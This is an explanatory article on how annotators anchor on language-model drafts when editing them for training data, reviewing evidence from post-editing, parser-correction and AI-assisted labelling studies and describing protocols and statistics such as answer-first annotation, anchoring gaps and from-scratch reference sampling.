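# Annotation protocols that reduce anchoring on model drafts

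## What happens when people edit a model's draft instead of writing their own answer?

Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots and writing assistants, on a very large body of text and then teach them to respond to requests, relying heavily on examples from people. An annotator, usually a paid worker, reads a request (the prompt) and either writes a good answer or judges a model's answers. Good answers take a long time to write, so many projects ask the annotator to revise a model's draft instead, a method called revision-based data collection. The edited text tends to stay closer to the draft than an answer the same person would have written unaided, and the draft's errors and slants can then pass into the next model as if a human had approved them.

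Each item in a dataset of edited drafts has three parts: the prompt, the draft and the edited text. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) call these x, y and y′ in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*. They model the editor as a probability distribution q(y′ | x, y), which gives the chance of each possible final text for a given prompt and draft. An annotator who changes nothing still produces a data point, with y′ equal to y. A from-scratch reference, written by someone who has seen no draft for the item, depends on x alone, and the difficulty with edited text comes from its added dependence on y.

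Developers mostly use the edited draft in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to reproduce y′ when it receives x, including the words the annotator left unchanged. Or they treat y′ as the better answer in a preference pair with y, and train the model to make y′ more likely relative to y. Misra and colleagues also measure the size of the edit, which the model can learn to keep small. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) describes an advantage of preference pairs from edits in machine translation. An editor creates the better text and knows that it should be better, whereas in an ordinary comparison the annotator only picks between two texts that somebody else supplied.

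A partial edit does much more harm when a model is trained to imitate the edited answer than when the edit is used only as a comparison with the draft. Misra and colleagues point out that a user may improve a draft only partly and leave it far from the best answer. The edited answer y′ is still better than the draft y, so the comparison is correct, but y′ is a poor example to imitate.

Large projects do collect edits to model drafts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its models of that year, describes image tasks in which annotators could correct inaccuracies in the preferred answer. Meta left this step optional because of a trade-off between volume and quality. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) collected much more extensive edits for *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, hiring 18 professional writers to edit 1,057 model-written paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction.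 The writers made 8,035 edits, and the resulting data ranks each edited paragraph above its original. In a paragraph about a regular visit to a Japanese restaurant, the writer replaced a stock line about humming conversation and clinking chopsticks with the detail that this was a father-daughter dinner, a habit of two years since the mother's death. Despite this substantial revision, the writer kept the draft's opening and its nodding chef in place.

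### A light edit, measured

In an invented example, the prompt is "In two sentences, explain what caused the Irish famine of the nineteenth century." The model's draft gives the wrong date (the famine began in 1845). Its framing is also questionable, because food continued to leave Ireland while people starved, and historians still argue over how many lives a different policy would have saved. A hurried annotator corrects the date but leaves the framing. If the same annotator had seen only the prompt, they might have written the text in the last row.

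| Version | Text | Edits from the draft | TER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | The famine began in 1854 when blight killed the potatoes. Nobody could have prevented it. | | |
| Light edit | The famine began in 1845 when blight killed the potatoes. Nobody could have prevented it. | 1 | 1/17 = 6% |
| Independent answer | The famine began in 1845 after blight ruined the potatoes. The government let food exports continue. | 9 | 9/18 = 50% |

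The last column gives the translation edit rate (TER). Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006) defined it in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* as the smallest number of edits that turns one text into another, divided by the length of the second text. One edit inserts, deletes or replaces a single word, or moves a run of words to another place. Punctuation marks count as words, and a wrong capital counts as an edit.

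The light edit replaces one word in a text of fifteen words and two full stops, which is 1/17, or about 6%. Turning the draft into the independent answer means replacing the date, "when", "killed" and all five words of the closing sentence, then adding a sixth word to that sentence. That makes nine edits over a length of eighteen, or 50%. The annotator's corrected version is still eight edits from the independent answer, or 44%.

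TER compares wording rather than meaning, so a wrong date counts as much as a harmless synonym. In an example from Snover and colleagues, a translation scores 31% even though its only difference in meaning from the reference is the missing word "American". In *Edit Distances and Their Applications to Downstream Tasks*, do Carmo and Kanojia (2024) argue more broadly that such distances capture editors' actual work only imperfectly.

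A low TER between draft and edit also doesn't prove that anything went wrong, because a flawless draft needs no edits and scores zero. One needs to know what people would have written without the draft. Snover and colleagues made that comparison for 100 Arabic sentences. The output of two translation systems was on average 49.6 edits per hundred words from the nearest of four independent human translations, but 33.5 from versions that editors made by correcting the output. The researchers had coached those editors to change as little as possible, so much of the difference comes from that instruction.

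### Why a draft's wording survives

In the famine example, the annotator leaves the sentence "Nobody could have prevented it" unchanged. There are at least three possible reasons, and the dataset contains the same words whichever is true. The annotator may agree with the sentence, and would have agreed without seeing the draft. They may doubt it but leave it to save effort, because the date was the obvious error, rewriting the sentence would mean reading about grain exports, and another item is waiting. Or the draft may have changed their judgement, so that they had no view until they read the draft's and now find it natural.

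Psychologists have studied anchoring on numbers since Tversky and Kahneman described it in 1974. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) defines anchoring in the usual way, as a bias in which exposure to an arbitrary initial value moves later estimates toward that value. For edited text, the definition needs to be broadened to mean a draft's influence on the final text beyond what the annotator would have written or endorsed independently. The definition includes "endorsed" because few annotators would have produced the draft's exact phrasing alone, yet much of it may be good. Where the annotator agrees with the phrasing, it is sound data, and the time saved is the point of the method. If the phrasing survives only because the annotator avoided the effort of changing it or because the draft shifted their judgement, the data is faulty, since it records an approval the annotator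 would otherwise have withheld.

The translation study provides small but clean evidence that drafts influence editors partly by saving them effort. After the editors had finished, Snover and colleagues had other annotators check the corrected sentences for fluency and meaning without seeing the system's output. These annotators changed another 0.63 words per sentence on average, which raised the measured edit rate, because the original editors "had typically erred in favor of the system output". Almost all the fixes were to slips such as verb agreement or tense, which the editors had overlooked rather than judged correct.

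Most of the evidence that model text shifts people's judgement comes from studies of writing with autocomplete. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant that argued one side. The assistant changed both the opinions in the posts and those the writers gave in a survey afterwards. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, found the same shift in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants, most of whom were unaware of it. *Science Advances* published the study in March 2026, and Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the questions included the death penalty and standardised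 testing. Laziness does not easily explain a change that shows up in a later survey, because the suggested text is no longer there to accept.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens. They replayed writing sessions to 19 participants shortly afterwards, asking what had been going on at each moment, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Suggestions appeared after a pause of about two seconds, often before the writer had worked out what to say. The writer then turned to judging the suggestion and built on it if it seemed agreeable. Participants felt in full control throughout because in principle they could always change the text.

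In the logs, writers who saw suggestions on a topic were more likely to cover that topic in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text the writers had accepted directly. So a draft can steer an answer even when the annotator writes every sentence, and an edit-distance metric like TER would count that answer as a thorough revision.

It is uncertain how far this applies to annotators. These assistants suggested fragments while people were writing, and the researchers had set them to take a side. Someone revising a finished draft sees the whole argument at once, which might make the slant easier to spot or might leave less room for their own ideas. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) suggests that paid annotators are not immune. It reports that crowdworkers anchored on model suggestions when labelling deliberately ambiguous material, and leaves open whether domain experts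 would resist better.

### How much of the model's style editors remove

The most direct measurements of edited drafts come from *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 100 fluent English speakers online and had each choose six kinds of writing in which a personal voice matters, such as wedding vows or a letter of apology. Participants first noted details to include in each piece. They wrote two pieces from their notes without a model's help. For the others, OpenAI's o4-mini turned the notes into a draft, which the participant spent at least two minutes editing to reflect their own style. The analysis covers 81 people, after the researchers excluded those who did not finish and those who never edited a draft. People who never edit are about as anchored as possible, so the results probably understate anchoring a little.

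To compare styles, the researchers used LUAR, an embedding model that turns each text into a list of numbers and is designed to give similar lists to texts by the same author. On the participants' unaided texts, it identified the right author out of 81 candidates 45% of the time, against about 1% by chance. That is respectable for short texts, but LUAR still makes many errors. The effect sizes below are Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

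Editing made the drafts more like the participant's own unaided writing (g = 0.55) and less like model text (g = −0.41). It also brought them closer to that participant's style than to other people's, so participants were doing more than making the prose sound human.

Editing closed only a small part of the gap between the model's drafts and the participants' own writing. Edited texts remained closer to model text than to the writer's unaided texts (g = −1.43). On tasks where participants gave style the highest importance, editing raised similarity to their own writing from about 0.51 to 0.56 and lowered similarity to model text from 0.73 to 0.69. Edited texts were also more alike across writers than unaided texts were (g = 1.42), though less alike than the unedited drafts. A participant's edited text resembled other participants' edited texts more than it resembled that participant's own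 unaided writing (g = 1.14).

Some of the model's style is easy to trace in the edited texts. Participants deleted 23% of the 254 em dashes in the drafts, and the edited texts had five times as many contractions. But the drafts used words like "exploring" and "guiding" some 15 to 30 times each, while the unaided texts hardly used them at all, and participants removed each only twice. One participant editing a set of wedding vows changed the opening "My love" to "My soon to be husband", replaced "quick wit" with "love", and altered fewer than one word in ten overall. By the embedding measure, the edited vows were no closer to the participant's own style than the draft was.

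The writers rated their edited texts as just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone (g = 0.01), and 58 of the 81 said they would rather edit a draft than write unaided the next time style mattered. Baumler and colleagues offer two explanations. Participants may have missed the remaining traces of the model, or they may have noticed them but not counted them as part of what makes writing their own. The first explanation is closer to anchoring, while the second would mean that participants agreed with the draft, which is not a fault in the data. The study can't show how much each contributed.

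The study's main weakness is that the edited and unaided texts came from different writing tasks. A person's apology may not sound like their wedding vows, so the study may understate how well people recovered their own style. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing the edited texts with model text written for the same tasks as the unaided samples, so that both comparisons were across tasks. Still, if a person's style varies more from task to task than a model's does, part of the −1.43 reflects that. A second embedding model gave an even larger gap (g = −2.30), but it shares the problem. The result may also matter less for annotators who make training data, because they usually follow a guideline and aren't asked to write in their own style. The loss of variety across writers is probably a bigger concern for their employer, and no annotator could notice it from a single item.

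*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) compares what people write themselves with how they edit a model's draft on the same topic. In its main experiment, 1,501 British adults wrote a paragraph on each of three political propositions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced a paragraph on the same proposition from the writer's numerical rating, bullet points or full text, and the writer had to edit it until it reflected their opinion. Writers changed the model's paragraph in only 23% of cases. Most of the changes were tiny, with a median similarity of 0.96 between the original and edited versions, where 1 means identical.

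Laziness alone probably doesn't explain that edit rate, because the writers also had to choose between the two paragraphs, and they strictly preferred the model's in 63% of 4,503 cases. Choosing their own would have taken no extra work, since it was already there. About half of those who preferred the model's version said it expressed their opinion better than their own had. This is a good deal of evidence that writers often agreed with the model's text, so an unedited sentence is not necessarily a failure by the annotator.

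More than 10,000 readers, who did not know how the paragraphs were written, rated the model-assisted ones as more extreme in opinion (by 4.5 points on a scale of 100) and more confident (by 7.8 points) than the same writers' unaided paragraphs. Most of the writers had said they did not want a model to make them seem more extreme. So people can sincerely endorse a text as a whole even when it has a property they say they don't want. An annotator's approval of a finished edit is therefore weaker evidence of independent agreement than it seems, and an annotation project that wants better evidence has to change an earlier step in the workflow.

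### Four places to intervene

Four protocols try to do this, and they act at different points.

- The answer-first protocol acts before the draft appears: the annotator submits an own answer and only then sees the model's, as in the labelling project *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which showed model outputs only after annotators had made their initial judgements.
- Delayed or partial reveal acts at the moment of display, by holding the draft back for a set time or until the annotator asks for it, or by showing only a part of the model's help, such as an outline or one sentence at a time.
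- Showing several different drafts acts while the annotator reads and revises, since no single wording is then the obvious default.
- Mixing in from-scratch references acts when the project assigns items and assembles the dataset: some prompts go to people who never see a draft, and their answers both enter the training data and give the project something to measure its edited texts against.

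## What do references written from scratch reveal, and how many are needed?

A project that mostly edits drafts can use from-scratch references in three ways. They provide a baseline for measuring how strongly the drafts influence the edited texts. They help correct figures that the project computes from edited texts, such as an average rating or a model's test score. The project can also add them to the training data to dilute the edited examples. A few hundred references are often enough for measurement and correction, but the number needed for dilution is proportional to the size of the whole dataset.

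### Measuring the pull

*Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) describes a professional who completed a form of technical and pricing questions by working from a system's draft. The blank form contained 26% of the ten-word sequences in the finished document. After excluding this boilerplate, the researchers found that 20.5% of the professional's answer text matched the system's. The matching phrases were so specific that coincidence was unlikely, but nobody answered the same form without seeing the draft, so it is unknown how much of the matching text a person would have written anyway.

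The anchoring gap supplies the missing comparison. It is the mean similarity of edited texts to their drafts, minus the mean similarity of from-scratch texts to the same drafts:

gap = mean of s(y′, y) − mean of s(h, y)

Here y is the draft, y′ the edited text, h the from-scratch text and s a similarity score, for example one minus TER.

*DivEMT* (Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues, 2022) provides an example of the calculation. Professionals translated "Inland waterways can be a good theme to base a holiday around" into Dutch. The machine's draft ended "om een vakantie rond te zetten", roughly "to put a holiday around". The editor changed only the last word, to "organiseren". Another translator, who had no draft, ended the sentence with "voor een vakantie" ("for a holiday"). Measured against the draft, the edited sentence has a TER of 1/13 (8%) and the unaided one 6/11 (55%). Subtracting each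 from 1 gives similarities of 0.92 and 0.45, a gap of 0.47. A different unaided translation might have been closer to the draft by chance, so only the average over many items is informative.

The person who writes a reference from scratch has to be different from the person who edits the draft for the same item. Someone who edits first has already seen the draft when they write, and someone who writes first edits with their own answer in mind, which turns the comparison into a test of the answer-first protocol. But two people differ in skill and habits, and prompts differ in difficulty. If the strongest writers get the from-scratch work, or if annotators can choose to edit the easy items, the gap between the two sets of references will partly reflect those choices. To prevent this, the project generates a draft for every item, randomly assigns which people see it, and gives everyone the same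 guideline.

Sarti and colleagues rotated the work instead of relying on chance alone. Their 18 translators, three for each of six languages, covered 112 documents. In each language, every document was translated from scratch, by editing one system's output, and by editing a second system's output. The order of these three conditions differed between translators. Each translator worked in every condition, so a fast or unusually free translator affected all three.

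The gap doesn't separate harmful anchoring from agreement with the draft, so someone also has to judge whether the edited version is worse.

### Correcting a parser's output

*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) included such a judge. Annotators marked the grammar of 360 sentences (6,979 words and punctuation marks) from essays by learners of English. For each word, an annotator gives the part of speech, the word it depends on (its head) and the relation between the two. In "she reads books", "she" and "books" both depend on "reads", as its subject and object. Programs called parsers do this automatically, and annotation projects commonly have people correct a parser's output, much as an annotator edits a draft.

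Five MIT students did the annotation, after two months of training and five months on a similar project. The researchers assigned their roles at random for each sentence. One student annotated the sentence from scratch and another reviewed that annotation. Two more each corrected the output of a different parser, Turbo or RBG. This produced three gold standards, which are annotations that researchers treat as correct. The fifth student judged the places where the standards disagreed, without knowing which was which. The reviewers also didn't know the source of what they were correcting, and every line of the template had a mark meant to discourage passive approval.

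Berzak and colleagues then scored both parsers against all three standards. The labelled attachment score is the percentage of words whose head and relation are both right.

| Gold standard | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| Corrected RBG output | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The two parsers are practically equal when scored against the from-scratch standard. Turbo gains almost 7 points when the standard is a correction of its own output, and RBG gains almost 6, so a developer could make either one look better by choosing whose output the annotators correct. On average, a parser's errors appear to fall by 36% when it is scored against a correction of its own output. Each parser also gains between 2 and 3 points when the standard is a correction of the other's output. The two parsers must therefore share some choices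 that people don't make when working from scratch but will accept when correcting a draft.

The judges' verdicts show that some of these accepted choices were wrong. The next table gives the percentage of disagreements in which the judge preferred the from-scratch version, with the number of disagreements in brackets.

| Compared with | Part of speech | Head | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected Turbo output, all disagreements | 64.32 (199) | 63.96 (444) | 61.50 (439) |
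| Corrected RBG output, all disagreements | 56.72 (201) | 61.38 (435) | 57.73 (440) |
| Approved choices that only Turbo had made | 85.42 (48) | 78.69 (122) | 80.73 (109) |
| Approved choices that only RBG had made | 73.81 (42) | 77.98 (109) | 77.78 (108) |
| Approved choices that both parsers had made | 51.85 (243) | 58.49 (424) | 51.57 (415) |

When a reviewer had approved a choice that only one parser made, the judges preferred the from-scratch version at least 74% of the time. When both parsers had made the same choice, the preference nearly disappeared for parts of speech and relations, but for heads it was still 58.49%, which is statistically significant. Berzak and colleagues conclude that shared choices are accurate enough to save annotation time, and suggest that people review those and annotate the rest from scratch.

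That conclusion looks a little generous given the figures for heads. Of the 424 shared choices in dispute, the from-scratch version won 248 and lost 176, a margin of 72. Its margin was 131 among the 231 choices specific to one parser. Shared choices do much less harm on average, but there are so many more of them that they account for about a third of the net loss.

The design also favours the from-scratch standard, because a writer and a reviewer worked on each of its sentences, whereas only one person worked on each corrected parse. Some of the judges' preference may reflect that extra labour. Disagreement between standards is normal. In a separate test on newspaper sentences, two from-scratch annotations still differed on about 6% of heads after independent reviews, and the from-scratch and corrected standards for the learners' essays differed by a similar amount. The evidence of anchoring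 is the direction of the differences, which tend to favour whichever parser supplied the first version.

With a better parser, the loss of quality may disappear. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023) tested a parser that got both head and relation right for about 91% of words in Czech text. Four annotators rotated between correcting its output and working from scratch, and nobody annotated the same text twice. The corrected output scored 95.0 for accuracy and the from-scratch annotation 94.5, each with a standard deviation of about half a point. When annotators also had automatic rule checks and a second kind of annotation on screen, the scores were 96.6 and 96.8 respectively. With only 2,500 words per condition, the experiment could have missed a small loss, but when the parser is right nine times in ten, a loss like the one the judges found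 among parser-specific choices can affect few words.

These results apply only partly to prose drafts. A word usually has one correct syntactic head, so an expert can say whether an annotator should have changed the draft's choice. A prose draft can contain no errors and still narrow what people write, which an accuracy test would not detect.

### Labels without a single right answer

Interpretive labels are closer to prose in this respect. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, crowdworkers read 200 excerpts from group conversations about Covid vaccination in New York and marked which of 20 themes applied. Five people labelled each excerpt unaided. Other groups of five first saw GPT-4's suggested labels, either as a plain list, as a list credited to AI, or as options already highlighted. Each annotator took part in only one condition. A theme counted if three of the five chose it. The 2025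 conference version reports 350 annotators and 7,000 annotations across this dataset and a similar one from Boston, while the preprint reports 410 annotators.

The group's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% when people worked unaided and by 81% to 87% when they had seen its suggestions. When all five had to agree, the overlap rose from 8% to 38% with highlighted options. Such a shift can change what a researcher concludes about the community. Unaided annotators found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 excerpts, while those with a list of suggestions found it in 19, which moved it from the rarest of the personal motives for vaccination to a tie for second place.

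GPT-4 also scored much higher when its labels were compared with those of people who had seen its suggestions. Its average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the aided ones. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. In a separate version of the experiment with Llama 3.1, that model's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. Neither model had changed between the two comparisons. Testing a model against labels that people made by reviewing its output inflates its score in this way.

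No judge compared the assisted and unaided labels, so it isn't clear how much of the shift was harmful. A person with 20 themes to consider will miss some that fit, and a suggestion can be a useful reminder. But GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more closely (0.62) than either did with unaided people, which suggests that the two models apply the themes similarly to each other and differently from people. Annotators took longer with GPT-4's help (66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 unaided), though they also had to answer a question about the quality of that help.

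### References that turned out to be edited drafts

The annual WMT competition compares translation systems, partly by how closely their output matches a human reference. The organisers tell the agencies that supply these references to work from scratch. *Detecting Post-edited References and Their Effect on Human Evaluation* (Kloudová, Bojar and Popel, 2021) describes the accidental discovery that the Czech reference for 2020 was suspiciously close to the output of one competitor, an anonymised online service listed as ONLINE-B. In 104 of 130 documents, the reference was closer to ONLINE-B than to the best system in the competition. The agency then admitted that its translator had edited machine output instead of working from scratch.

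The effect was large enough to reverse a ranking. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by the word sequences it shares with a reference. Against the edited reference, ONLINE-B scored 41.1 and the best system, from Charles University, scored 35.9. Kloudová and colleagues hired two translators to produce new references, and the university's system scored higher against both, by 36.5 to 31.1 and by 30.2 to 26.4. Human judges also preferred it. One of the three researchers had built that system, but the competition's official human ratings also ranked it above ONLINE-B.

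The edited reference was still a good translation. Judges gave it 8.17 out of 10, 2.55 points above the draft and higher than the university's system. The editor improved fluency more than meaning and left in some of the draft's mistakes. For example, the draft made "Taco Tuesday", a custom of going out for tacos, sound like the name of a restaurant, and the editor added a preposition that made the misreading explicit. The reference would probably have worked fairly well as a text to imitate, but it failed as a standard for comparing systems because it favoured the one that had supplied the draft.

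*Potential and Limits of Using Post-edits as Reference Translations for MT Evaluation* (Popović, Arčan and Lommel, 2016) found the same bias with four systems and 653 news sentences. Each system scored highest against the corrected version of its own output. One system's BLEU score was 41.0 against that version and 12.7 against an independent reference. Corrected versions of different systems' output differed from each other by 34 to 43 edits per hundred words, and from the independent reference by about 70.

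That figure of 70 is probably too high. *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019), which uses the same collection, explains why. The texts were originally Czech, and the independent translators worked from the Czech, whereas the systems worked from translations of it into other languages. If from-scratch writers and editors receive different prompts, their texts will differ for reasons unrelated to the drafts.

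Toral compared edited machine translations with from-scratch translations in three collections to see whether editing leaves a recognisable style. The vocabulary of the edited translations was 1.2% to 4.8% less varied in every language pair, and that of raw machine output was less varied still. The edited translations also followed the source language's word-class patterns more closely than the from-scratch ones did.

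In one of the other collections, professionals edited the subtitles but volunteers, not necessarily professionals, wrote the from-scratch versions, so the two sets differ in who wrote them as well as how. In the cleanest comparison, professionals translated 1,000 Chinese news sentences into English both ways from the original text, and the loss of variety was the largest, at 4.8%. Toral grants that variety isn't always good, since technical translation needs consistent terms. A loss of this size, like the convergence that Baumler and colleagues found, doesn't show in a single text.

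### How many references a measurement needs

The number depends on how small a gap the project wants to detect and how much similarity scores vary from item to item. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give planning formulas for comparing two groups. If the groups have the same variance and there are no predictions to draw on, these reduce to a textbook rule:

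items per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / difference² ≈ 15.7 × variance / difference²

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose similarity to the draft has a standard deviation of 0.2 (a variance of 0.04) and the goal is to detect a gap of 0.05. The project then needs 15.7 × 0.04 / 0.0025, or about 251 edited texts and 251 from-scratch ones. Detecting a gap of 0.10 takes 63 of each, and detecting a gap of 0.02 takes 1,570.

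The study needs fewer items if both groups use the same ones, because some prompts lead everyone towards the draft's wording. The calculation then uses the variance of the difference within each item and half the multiplier. If the two similarity scores have a correlation of 0.5, about 126 items are enough, with one person editing the draft and another writing from scratch for each item.

In practice the number will often be higher, because Chen and colleagues assume independent observations, whereas texts by one writer resemble each other. If each writer supplies 25 texts and 5% of the variance lies between writers, the usual correction multiplies the requirement by 1 + 24 × 0.05, or 2.2, raising it from 251 to about 550. Having many writers produce a few references each is therefore better than having three writers produce them all.

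From-scratch references aren't needed to determine which of two editing protocols leaves less anchoring. If both protocols use the same drafts, their gaps are measured from the same baseline, which cancels out when one gap is subtracted from the other. The references are needed to measure how much anchoring remains under the better protocol.

### Correcting an average

Edited texts are plentiful but biased, while from-scratch references are scarce. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a way to combine plentiful predictions with a small set of trusted measurements. Its central quantity is the "rectifier", a measure of how far off the predictions are, which researchers estimate from the items where they have both. Here a property of the edited text serves as the prediction, and the same property of a from-scratch answer is the thing to predict:

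corrected average = average over items with only an edited text + average of (from-scratch value − edited value) over items with both

Suppose a team has collected edited answers to 2,000 prompts and wants to know how confident its annotators' own answers would have sounded to readers. It picks 100 of the prompts at random and has other people answer them from scratch. Readers then rate how confident each answer sounds, out of 100. The edited answers to the other 1,900 prompts average 70. On the 100 selected prompts, the edited answers average 69 and the from-scratch answers average 61. The correction is 61 − 69 = −8, so the corrected average is 70 − 8 = 62.

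This estimate is right on average no matter how biased the edited texts are, provided that the 100 prompts are a random sample of the 2,000. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the same estimator is also right on average in model evaluation. The estimate is more precise than the 100 references alone only if edited answers predict from-scratch ones well enough. According to Chen and colleagues, its variance is the variance of the predictions divided by the number of items that have only a prediction, plus the variance of the prediction errors divided by the number of items that have both a prediction and the value it predicts. If the ratings of edited and from-scratch answers in the example each have a standard deviation of 15 and their correlation is 0.8, the standard error is 1.0 point. With from-scratch references alone, the standard error would be 1.5 points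 for 100 references, and the project would need about 220 to reduce it to 1.0.

Strong anchoring can eliminate this advantage. The "basing decisions on data" theme appeared in 19 of 200 excerpts with suggestions and in 4 without. Even if all 4 were among the 19, applying the correction in full would give almost twice the standard error of ignoring the assisted labels. Multiplying the predictions by a weight, in this case about 0.2, would fix this. Chen and colleagues show that with the best weight and plenty of predictions, the number of references needed falls by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation. The reduction would be 64% in the confidence example, but less than 20% for this vaccine theme.

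The method corrects only the average and doesn't change the training examples. The project would know that its 2,000 answers sound about 8 points too confident, but not which sentences an annotator should have changed, and a model trained on those answers would still learn from the overconfident text. The corrected figure also describes what people would have written unaided, which isn't always better. The Czech editor's version was much better than its draft, and for some tasks an edited answer may be more accurate than one written from scratch. For factual accuracy, it makes more sense to have experts check a sample of the edited answers than to correct the average towards the from-scratch level.

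Adding from-scratch references to the training data lowers the average gap only in proportion to their share. If a fifth of the examples are written from scratch and the gap in the rest is 0.10, the average gap is 0.08. Lowering it to 0.05 would mean writing half the dataset from scratch, which costs much more per example. Whether a model trained on the mix is any better needs a separate test. A project can also train on the from-scratch references it has already bought for measurement at no extra cost, except for those it reserves as a test set that no draft has influenced.

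## Does it help to write an answer before seeing the draft?

Under the answer-first protocol, every annotator writes a reference answer from scratch before seeing the draft. Similar steps have helped people notice bad suggestions when choosing between fixed options. For written answers, the closest test found no clear benefit, although it was too small to rule one out. The more dependable benefit is the first answer itself, which the project can keep whatever the annotator does after reading the draft.

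### Steps and choices

For each item, the protocol runs like this:

1. The annotator reads the prompt and the guideline, with no draft on screen.
2. The annotator writes an answer and submits it.
3. The interface stores that answer and shows the draft beside it.
4. The annotator submits a final answer, which can be the first one unchanged, an edited draft or a mixture of the two.

The project has to decide how much the annotator writes in step 2. A full answer is a from-scratch reference and can go straight into the dataset. A list of key points takes less time and commits the annotator to some content, but the wording, order and tone still come from the draft. Participants in Baumler and colleagues' study made such notes before the model wrote anything, and their edited texts were still closer to model text than to their own writing.

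Another choice is whether to lock the first answer. If annotators can edit it after reading the draft, they may change it to match, and it is then no longer independent. Locking the stored version prevents this, and annotators can still work on a copy. It probably also matters whether the editing box at step 4 starts with the annotator's own answer or the draft, because an annotator in a hurry will submit whatever is already there. If that is the draft, the result is the same as in ordinary revision.

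Finally, the project has to decide which answers to keep. If it keeps only the first answers, it's an ordinary from-scratch project, and the drafts serve at most as the rejected responses in preference pairs. The final answers include whatever the annotator learned from the draft, such as a forgotten fact, along with any remaining anchoring. Keeping both takes almost no extra work and lets the project see what each annotator changed. But the project can't assume that the final answer is better, because a persuasive wrong draft may lead someone to abandon a right answer. First answers may also be worse than ordinary from-scratch references, because annotators know they will see a draft afterward.

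### Measuring how far an answer moves

Researchers who study how people take advice have a simple measure for this situation, the weight of advice:

weight = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose someone estimates that a job will take 40 hours, hears a colleague say 60 and settles on 50. The weight on the advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. It would be 0 if the person ignored the advice and 1 if they adopted it completely.

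*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) applies the measure to pathology experts, who assessed a case, saw an AI system's recommendation and then assessed the case again. The average weight was 0.51, so on average the final assessments lay about halfway between the experts' first assessments and the system's recommendations. The figure excludes cases in which the recommendation equalled the first assessment, because the formula would divide by zero. The recommendations also seemed to have more influence under time pressure. An average near a half can arise because everyone compromises, or because half the people adopt the advice and the rest ignore it.

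Text has no number line, but one can replace the distances with a similarity score s that equals 1 for identical texts. The following version is an illustration, not an established measure:

weight = (s(final, draft) − s(first, draft)) / (1 − s(first, draft))

The weight is the anchoring gap for a single item, with both texts written by the same person, divided by the largest value that gap could take. If similarity is measured by counting word edits between each text and the same draft, the weight is the fraction of the original edits that have disappeared.

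In the famine example, the independent answer was nine edits away from the draft, which ended by claiming that nobody could have prevented the famine. Suppose the annotator wrote the independent answer before seeing the draft.

| Final answer | Edits from the draft | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, unchanged | 9 | 0 |
| First answer, with the draft's closing sentence in place of its own | 3 | 0.67 |
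| First answer, with the draft's closing sentence added at the end | 10 | −0.11 |
| Draft, unchanged | 0 | 1 |

In the third row, the weight is negative even though the draft's doubtful sentence is now in the dataset, because the longer text needs more edits to turn it back into the draft. A project should therefore also count the sentences or claims that appear in the draft and the final answer but not in the first answer.

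As with the anchoring gap, a high weight isn't necessarily bad. An annotator whose first answer gave the wrong date should change it if the draft has the right one.

### Catching wrong suggestions

The best-known evidence for answering first comes from decisions rather than writing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three cognitive forcing functions, interface steps that make a person think before accepting a suggestion. They showed online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour, choosing each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI system recommended a swap, but on a quarter of the questions it recommended replacing a different ingredient from the main source of carbohydrates. The analysis covers 199 people, most of whom worked under two of the study's conditions.

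In two conditions, the suggestion appeared immediately, with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. One of these also showed the system's confidence when it was low. Three other conditions added a forcing step. In the update condition, an answer-first protocol, people made a choice before seeing the suggestion and could then change it. In the wait condition, a message about the AI processing the image appeared for 30 seconds before the suggestion. In the on-demand condition, people had to click a button to see the suggestion. Another condition offered no AI help.

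| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the main ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong AI on the main ingredient | | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best complete swap, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Made the best complete swap, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the wrong AI on the complete swap | | 30% | 26% |

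When the system was wrong about the main ingredient, people followed it 48% of the time with a forcing step and 64% without one. People with the forcing step found the right ingredient more than three times as often as those without it, but still did much worse than people with no system. For the complete swap, overreliance (accepting wrong output) also fell, but so little that it could be chance.

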